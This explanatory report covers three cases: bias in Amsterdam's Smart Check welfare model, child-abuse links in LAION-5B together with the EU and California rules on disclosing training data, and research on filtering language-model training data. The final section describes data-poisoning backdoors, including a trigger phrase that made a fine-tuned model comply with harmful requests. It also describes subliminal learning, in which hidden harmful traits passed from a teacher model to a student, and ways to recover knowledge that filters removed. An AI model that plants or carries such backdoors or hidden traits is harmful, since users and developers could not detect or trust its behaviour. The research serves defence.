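When the model is retrained with these weights, a mistake about a blameless non-Western applicant counts twice as much as a mistake about one with a faulty file. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions.

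Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so the weights could only work through the 15 features. For example, if having several registered addresses was more common among non-Western applicants with faulty files, those files would now count for less, and the model would rely less on addresses for every applicant. Other features would then matter more, which could raise scores for people who had no part in the original problem. Something like this may have happened to parents. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. The city had not checked its results for parents.

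Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied such side effects in simulated data, where they knew the true answer for every person. In one set of simulations, a group making up 20% of the population had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. After reweighting, the model flagged 11.1% of the smaller group, down from 12.6%, and 9.0% of the larger group, up from 8.5%. The method in effect moves both groups towards the population average, and the smaller group moves further because it starts further from that average.

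In these simulations, reweighting raised the miss rate in the smaller group from 30.7% to 36.8%. With a decision tree, the two groups had almost equal miss rates beforehand, and reweighting opened a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a team that watched only accuracy would not have noticed these changes. Ionescu and colleagues were thinking of medicine, where a missed case is a patient who goes without care. In a welfare check, a missed case is a person who avoids an investigation, and the harm falls on the people who get the extra flags. The simulated models also used group membership as an input, and Ionescu and colleagues caution that the effect may differ when a model has to rely on other features, as Smart Check did.

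In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged almost the same, as the city intended, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The gap between their false discovery rates grew substantially, and men were still wrongly flagged more often than women, but the city was not trying to correct either problem. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in its public Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists these advantages and does not give the pilot's results.

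### The pilot reverses the result

From June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model screened all new applications, nearly 1,600 in total, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The register gives the dates as April to July.

The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch people. Both biases were the reverse of those the city had found in its first test.

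One likely cause of the excess flags is the makeup of the training data. A model trained on files of which half are positive will score new applications as if about half of them were positive too. Suppose that only 7% of real applications need investigating, and that faulty and sound applications otherwise look just as they did in training. An application that scores 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance of needing investigation. This is only an illustration, because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and not a measured base rate, but it shows how a cut-off that is reasonable for the training files can be much too low for real applications. Lighthouse Reports reached the same conclusion from the pilot's large number of wrong flags, and thought a higher threshold would easily have solved that part of the problem.

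The reversal between groups is harder to explain. A low threshold produces more wrong flags in every group, and it can also change the gap between groups if their scores are distributed differently. Nothing in the published results shows that it changed the gap here.

Reweighting cannot fully explain the reversal, although it deliberately moved flags from one nationality group to the other. In a test of the reweighted model before the pilot, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants came out equal and men still came out worse than women. The results changed when the city used the same model on new applications. Reweighting is an especially poor explanation for the reversal between men and women, because the city never reweighted by sex. Something else must have changed between the test and the pilot, possibly the applicants, the way staff judged their files, or the threshold, if the city adjusted it.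 Chance may also have played a part, because the model wrongly flagged few people in each group in one summer.

Reweighting could still have worsened the effect of a change in the applicants. The weights correct for the gap between groups in the training files, so they overcorrect if the gap among new applicants is smaller. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) describes this weakness in many methods for training fair models, which assume that the link between group and label will be the same in use as in training. The paper suggests comparing the link in the training data with the link in a small sample of new cases.

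Amsterdam's training files may have exaggerated the gap, because they included only people whom the city had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers had referred Dutch applicants on weak evidence but non-Dutch applicants only on strong evidence, a larger share of the non-Dutch applications in the files would be faulty than of the Dutch ones, even if both groups made mistakes equally often. The city's finding that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often fits this explanation but does not prove it. The caseworkers' habits may have changed over the years, and the city would have needed to check a random sample of all applicants to learn the true base rates.

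The pilot's design also limits what anyone can conclude. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so its flags can't be compared with caseworker decisions on the same applications. The pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch citizens, the groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged most. That might reflect something about the applicants, or about how Amsterdam's staff decide that a file needs investigating, since they made that judgment in both cases.

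European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual files with the journalists, so the journalists wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned totals for eight demographic characteristics. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind. The journalists could confirm the main results this way, but they had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the totals largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. However, the city could not reproduce its original division of the files into training and test sets, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall pattern was the same.

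### The decision to stop

The people who worked on Smart Check did not think the pilot was a reason to abandon it. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. But he conceded that the city could not definitively rule out discrimination, and further tests would have meant more investigations of real people. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

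Some opponents had wanted the city to stop much earlier. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. It persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate and affected people's fundamental rights.

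Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had two objections. First, he argued that reweighting by migration background might still leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that nobody could check every such combination. The pilot and the results for parents partly support this, since problems appeared in groups for which the city had not tried to correct bias. Second, he argued that a government should not use records of past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do. Neither a bias test nor a fairer model could resolve this objection. He suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to support but have not applied.

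It is fair to say that the testing worked. The first test revealed a bias before it affected any applicant, the pilot revealed the next one within months, and the city stopped before the model could affect many more people. This contrasts sharply with DUO. But the people whom the model wrongly flagged during the pilot faced real investigations. The city could have tested the reweighted model on new applications as it had tested the first one on old ones, with staff checking the flags and no consequences for applicants. That might have revealed the reversal without harming anyone.

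Stopping the model also did not correct the bias against women and Dutch citizens that the city had found in caseworkers' decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center article that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

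## LAION-5B and the rules on documenting training data

Amsterdam's staff could have reread all 3,400 of their training files, but developers of image generators and chatbots train on billions of items that no person has looked at. They depend on automatic filters to remove harmful material and on written records to describe the data to others. LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion images on the web, was released with both filters and documentation. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that it linked to images of child sexual abuse.

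### How LAION built and filtered the index

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Each entry contains a link to an image and the text that accompanied it. The images stayed on their original websites, so anyone training a model had to download them. LAION wanted researchers outside a few large institutions to have the kind of data that companies kept private, such as the 400 million image-text pairs OpenAI had used to train CLIP, a model that scores how well a text describes an image. LAION gave this reason in *Datasheet for LAION-5B dataset*, a type of document that Gebru and colleagues had proposed.

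LAION then used CLIP to discard pairs in which the text did not fit the picture. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that this left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. The filter tests only whether the text matches, so a harmful picture with an accurate caption passes. LAION also published scores from other programs that estimated whether an entry was sexual, toxic or watermarked. The company Stability AI funded the project, and its image generator, Stable Diffusion, became the best-known product trained on the data.

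### What the Stanford researchers found

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. According to a news report quoted in *AI from Google Stable Diffusion and Others Poisoned by CSAM* (McHale, 2023), the researchers analysed the images and compared their digital fingerprints, called hashes, with those of known abuse images.

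Ordinary spot checks would almost certainly have missed these links. LAION removed 2,236 links, or about one in every 2.6 million. A random check of 10,000 entries would have had about a 0.4% chance of finding even one of them. A 95% chance would have required a sample of nearly 8 million. Fingerprints make the search practical because a computer can check the whole collection against them, but they find only images that somebody has already identified.

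LAION took the dataset offline for a safety review. LAION (2023) pointed out that it had developed and published its own "rigorous filters" and had distributed only links, not images. But Thiel told the news site 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". The same article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, cites public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed whether their data might contain such material.

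On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Stanford, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had helped it check the index against lists of known links and hashes. LAION removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 from the Stanford report. It regards the total as an upper limit because many of the links had probably stopped working (The Decoder, *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*), but the limit applies only to material on the lists.

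People with older copies can compare them with the new index and delete the same entries, but this doesn't work for a model already trained on the images. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, and the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

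### Why outsiders could check it

The Stanford team needed no permission from LAION, because the whole index was public. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish written descriptions of a dataset from access to it. Access can mean the full data, a sample, or only the ability to ask whether a particular item is included.

With a closed dataset, outsiders usually have only a description and the finished model. An auditor who fails to extract an abuse image from the model has not shown that the training data contained none, because the model may have learned from such an image without ever reproducing it. Other companies collect images from the same web, and some of their private datasets may contain the same material. The LAION case is therefore poor evidence that open datasets are worse than closed ones.

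Developers who release a model for download do not always release its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable "open" releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Openness also carries a risk, because people looking for abuse images can use a public list of links. Thiel thought a scrape of the entire web should have been confined to research, if anyone made it at all, and that LAION should have examined it far more rigorously before releasing it. A company could avoid the risk of publishing links by letting a child-protection organisation submit hashes and learn only whether they match. That would have been enough to find most of what the Stanford team confirmed. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires companies to answer such queries.

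### Three rules on training data

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and welfare. Under Article 10, their training data must be "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The EU has postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and welfare, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

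The US health-care score would probably have met the quoted standard, since its spending data were accurate and covered the right patients. But Article 10 also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The developers would have had to write down that they were treating cost as a measure of need, and a reviewer could have challenged that assumption. The public would not necessarily have seen the document. Shen and colleagues note that an auditor checking whether data are representative needs a large random sample or the full dataset, and that existing rules often don't provide for this access. They also argue that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers make other choices during training.

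Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a different duty. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using an official template. The template covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. It also covers how the developer respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. The summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights.

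The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents the template as a "common minimal baseline". The advocacy group Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission settled for broad ranges.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and open-source models are not exempt, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's market access or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

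California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of generative AI. They must post a "high-level" summary on their websites, including:

- where the data came from and roughly how many data points there are
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data

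The California law is meant to help consumers compare AI systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). But it doesn't define "high-level", prescribe a format for the disclosures, or assign an agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce it under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

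### What developers have published

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe a search they made in January 2026, in the first months of the EU duty to publish these summaries. They found four summaries from small developers and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

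Evaluators graded each document on 242 questions, scoring each one 0, 0.5 or 1 and giving more weight to the more important ones. The "transparency" grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The "usefulness" grade covers whether people can find, understand and act on it. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained on public data by stating that it follows the relevant privacy laws.

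The number of summaries then rose quickly. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 in early August 2026, just after enforcement began. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December the lab had counted 80 summaries. Its preliminary analysis found that another 46 models still lacked a required one. Companies also released new models in those months, so enforcement does not explain the whole increase.

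The quality of the summaries has improved much less. These are some of the grades in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which runs from A+ to F:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
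| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Of the 64 summaries with grades, 27 got D+ or lower for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains why. In August, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version. Common Crawl publishes new collections periodically, so without the version nobody can work out which pages a model learned from. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters for illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it did. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

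The grades have weaknesses. One evaluator scored each of the first five documents and then reviewed the scores with a second, so the lack of recorded disagreements is weak evidence that the scores are reliable. The method also treats optional questions as mandatory, which lowers the grades of companies that did only what the law required. Developers with simple data also have less to explain. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed images, got an A for usefulness partly because the template requires little information about licensed data. But these problems cannot explain missing answers to direct questions, such as which websites a company crawled.

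Companies complied faster with California's law, but their documents were similarly vague. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published theirs by the deadline, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*. OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in general terms, without details of particular datasets, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

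A broader survey, done before most of these documents appeared, also found that companies disclosed little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a regular assessment, scored 13 companies on 100 questions. The companies averaged 31% on questions about how they acquired training data and 15% on questions about its properties, such as size and mix of languages. Eight of the 13 scored zero on properties, and only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed.

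The average score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Some of this fall happened because the test was harder, with 55 new questions and stricter versions of others. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to give. Training data had also been a weak area in the two earlier editions.

### Why companies disclose so little

One reason companies don't disclose their training data is the risk of lawsuits. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, and Wan and colleagues think such litigation discourages companies from describing their data. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law if the penalty is smaller than the damages it could face after an honest disclosure. This argument is strong in California, where the penalty is $2,500, and weaker in Europe, where it can reach millions. The risk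 of lawsuits is a better explanation for companies' silence than a justification, since the EU wanted training data summaries partly so that copyright holders could enforce their rights.

Companies also regard their choice of data as a trade secret. xAI made this argument when it sued to overturn AB 2013, and a federal judge refused to block the law, according to AI CERTs' *California's Data Transparency Law*. The encyclopaedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* includes one reply, that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without revealing sensitive details. This is a good answer to xAI, but it also suggests that a company can comply while telling readers very little.

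IBM is better evidence that fuller disclosure is possible. It scored 95 out of 100 in the index and answered every question about training data. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide pressures. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies that do so scored higher as a group. Business customers may reward openness in a way that users of a free chatbot do not, so IBM's example doesn't show that OpenAI or Google could disclose as much with as little harm to their business.

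Paperwork is a weaker excuse for the largest companies, since small developers and public projects published the first EU summaries and still have most of the best grades.

### What a written record can prevent

The LAION case supports part of the argument for documentation. Stable Diffusion's developers had disclosed that they used the dataset, and Google had confirmed using LAION data for the first version of its image generator, Imagen. When the Stanford report came out, people could tell which products to ask about and who was responsible for them only because the developers had not kept their sources secret.

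But the record did not prevent the harm. LAION had published a datasheet and disclosed that it used Common Crawl, yet the dataset still contained the links, and someone had to search the index to find them. An EU summary with the same facts could earn a high grade, because evaluators grade the document without seeing the data.

Records can also be false, as the history of food labels shows. Those labels inspired many proposals for AI documentation, but when the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Shen and colleagues, who recount this history, expect AI disclosures to be harder to check, because an inspector can buy and test food but cannot recover a training dataset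 from a finished model. They recommend that lawmakers give one agency clear responsibility and enough money to enforce disclosure, and that researchers develop ways to verify what data a model was trained on without making that data public.

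## Filtering the training data of language models

Filtering training data can change what a model learns, whereas disclosing the data only lets outsiders know what the developer used. Since 2025, several teams have tested filters on data whose contents they controlled, so they could compare otherwise identical models trained with and without certain material. Filters worked well against hazardous scientific knowledge. They are much weaker against a handful of planted documents, and one model can pass a trait to another through text that shows no sign of it.

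### Keeping hazardous biology out

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller datasets, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, and anyone who can download the weights can recover that knowledge with a little more training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from gaining dangerous knowledge by keeping biology text that could help someone build a weapon out of the pretraining data. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford.

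Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for words on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. Because words such as "pathogen" also appear in harmless text, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then judged the rest by their meaning. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

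The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. For a milder version, they used the classifier in the last phase of training, which contains a lot of scientific text. This reduced the share of data removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

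O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and laboratory methods. The questions are a proxy, since none of the answers is itself dangerous. Test-takers could also score well without the knowledge, since always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46% right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately. On the harder version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than guessing. Their scores for general knowledge, reading and common sense did not noticeably fall.

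The filtered models were also hard to retrain, even when the researchers trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a harmful topic. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia articles, but training on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

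O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run 100 can run more at little extra cost. They expect finding the text to train on to be harder, and note that the question set and its documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. A well-funded group could afford that, but an amateur could not.

The filter failed when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when shown the abstract with the question. The models lacked the facts but could still read and reason about biology. This matters for systems that search the web, because a search puts the facts in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked these answers, so the two methods complement each other. However, no defence worked when the researchers both retrained the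 model and gave it the abstract. They add that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model, which limits how much extra harm the model does.

### Which filters work, and for what

A filter that keeps or drops whole documents can miss a dangerous paragraph in a harmless article. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering made training on medicine about 30 times less efficient, and token filtering made it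 more than 7,000 times less efficient. Both methods worked better on larger models. Even a mediocre classifier did well when set to remove more text, though this also removed some harmless text.

They also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which counters the common objection that a model must know about a danger in order to refuse to help with it.

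The objection is stronger for behaviour such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that a filter can remove the source of precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no special facts, so a model can learn it from almost anywhere in the data. This would explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested it directly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) draws a similar distinction between filtering out a whole field of science, which gives durable protection, and filtering for tendencies or narrow scientific topics, which does not.

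The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls filtering effective against some capabilities, but warns of high costs, errors across languages, and text that is harmful only in certain contexts. The experiments mostly avoided the last problem by targeting an existing set of questions or the whole of medicine, whereas a developer has to decide which virology text is useful and which is harmful.

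### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

If a biology filter misses a few documents, the model learns only a little biology, but the same number of missed documents matters much more when someone has planted them. In data poisoning, an attacker adds text to the training data to teach the model a hidden behaviour, often a backdoor that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase, so they will probably miss the backdoor.

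Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

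The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the standard amount of training data for each model size, about 20 tokens per parameter. The last row assumes that the clean documents had the same average length.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
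| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Poisoned share as a fraction | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 619,000 |
| Random sample needed for a 95% chance of including one poisoned document | 86,000 documents | 1.9 million documents |

A reviewer who read 10,000 random documents from the largest dataset would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would then have to recognise it. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant, the sample has to grow in proportion to the dataset to keep the same chance of finding one. An automatic filter can check every document, but it cannot find a newly written poisoned document by matching it against a list of known examples, which is how the Stanford team found known abuse images in LAION-5B.

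The models in these experiments produced gibberish after the trigger phrase, a behaviour that Anthropic calls low-stakes in its own account of the study. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safety training, which earlier research had found harder to implant.

Souly and colleagues tested a more harmful attack at the fine-tuning stage, training an existing model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Getting access to fine-tuning data is harder than publishing a web page, but developers often buy such data from outside contractors.

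A backdoor may also fade with further training. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, but the effect slowly weakened as the model was trained on clean text. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that companies apply before release, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a product.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. It also thinks that the attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data. These advantages help a large developer that can afford to search its own data. They are much less useful to someone who downloads a finished model and cannot see what it was trained on, as with most of the "open" releases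 that Mozilla examined.

### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a phenomenon they called subliminal learning, in which, unlike in data poisoning, no document contains anything that a filter could find, however good the filter is. It arises in distillation, the common practice of training one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher.

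*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and separators, and train a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. They don't give the student the instruction, and after training they ask it for its favourite animal.

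*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that had learned broadly harmful behaviour, and its students picked up that behaviour from numbers even after the researchers had removed those with negative associations.

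Cloud and colleagues then tried to find the trait in the data. They asked other language models to judge the data, and they put hundreds or thousands of the number lists in a model's prompt. Neither method identified the animal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026).

The number experiment works when teacher and student start from the same weights. Hadley and Gultepe think this is because the owl instruction changes the teacher's choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights, unrelated to owls or arithmetic. A copy of the model has the same connections, so learning to produce the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's preference for owls. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened the effect if the numbers carried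 a meaningful association, such as nines for a cat's nine lives, but the effect grew 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times in another. They tested only two fairly small models and one kind of noise, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't settle it.

### Why a student moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the shared starting point. A toy model with two weights, a and b, which both start at 0, illustrates the theorem. The model's preference for owls equals a, and its tendency to choose the number 87 equals a + b. Fine-tuning raises the teacher's a to 1, so its tendency to choose 87 also rises to 1.

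A student with both weights at 0 now learns to choose 87 as often as the teacher does. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Here both weights have the same effect, so they rise together and stop at 0.5, where a + b = 1. Training only on numbers has raised the student's liking for owls from 0 to 0.5.

The same reasoning works for any number of weights. Let Δ be the list of changes that separate the teacher from the shared starting point, and let g be the list of how strongly each weight affects the output in the training data. If the changes are small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by g · Δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. One step of training changes the student's weights by η(g · Δ)g, where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Comparing this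 step with the teacher's own change gives:

(student's step) · Δ = η(g · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the step cannot lead away from the teacher, and it leads towards the teacher whenever the two models' outputs differ. The subject of the output does not appear in the formula. If the models had different starting points, each would have its own g, and the square would become a product of two different numbers, which can be negative. For example, if a toy model's tendency to choose 87 were b − a, the same training would lower its liking for owls to −0.5.

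*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher, but real training takes many steps. Also, even if the student moves towards the teacher overall, a particular trait may not grow noticeably.

### Paraphrases, and eight more tasks

Developers rarely train on lists of random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They told a teacher model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. One version of the teacher was also told to love dolphins, and the other was not. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or lower out of 1, along with any that contained words related to dolphins. A third model rechecked a sample of the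 accepted paraphrases and rejected only about 2%.

Students of the dolphin-loving teacher still named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral one. When the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the increase was 18.1 points. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. Mentions of wolves and elephants rose by less than 3 points, and the result for owls was too uncertain to count. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, so this is an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but it shows that strict checks on meaning can miss one. Gisler and colleagues could not completely rule out faint differences in meaning, and no human checked all the paraphrases.

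In October 2026, Egan and colleagues reported transfer in eight types of task. Five were lists of colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments and minerals. The other three were everyday reasoning questions, summaries of news stories, and worked answers to maths problems, which Cloud and colleagues had already used to pass on harmful behaviour. Every task passed on a love of at least some of the nine animals tested. Lists of names did so for all nine, while news summaries passed on a love of whales almost every time but never a love of giraffes.

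### How fragile the effect is

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method produced meaningful transfer in one of four models and failed for a more complex bias, the statement that AI is superior to humans.

Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to the training method. Most experiments on downloadable models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the opening instruction that chat models receive before a conversation. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, and in 13% when the test left it out, compared with 9% before training.

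In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues confirmed that the effect is usually absent when all the weights are trained, but they restored it by adding penalties that limit how far the student can change. More data also made it stronger. A cautious developer might well add such penalties to prevent side effects.

These results make subliminal learning less worrying for pretraining, which changes all the weights. They offer less reassurance about fine-tuning, which often uses LoRA. The original experiments succeeded reliably on models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't explain how that service works.

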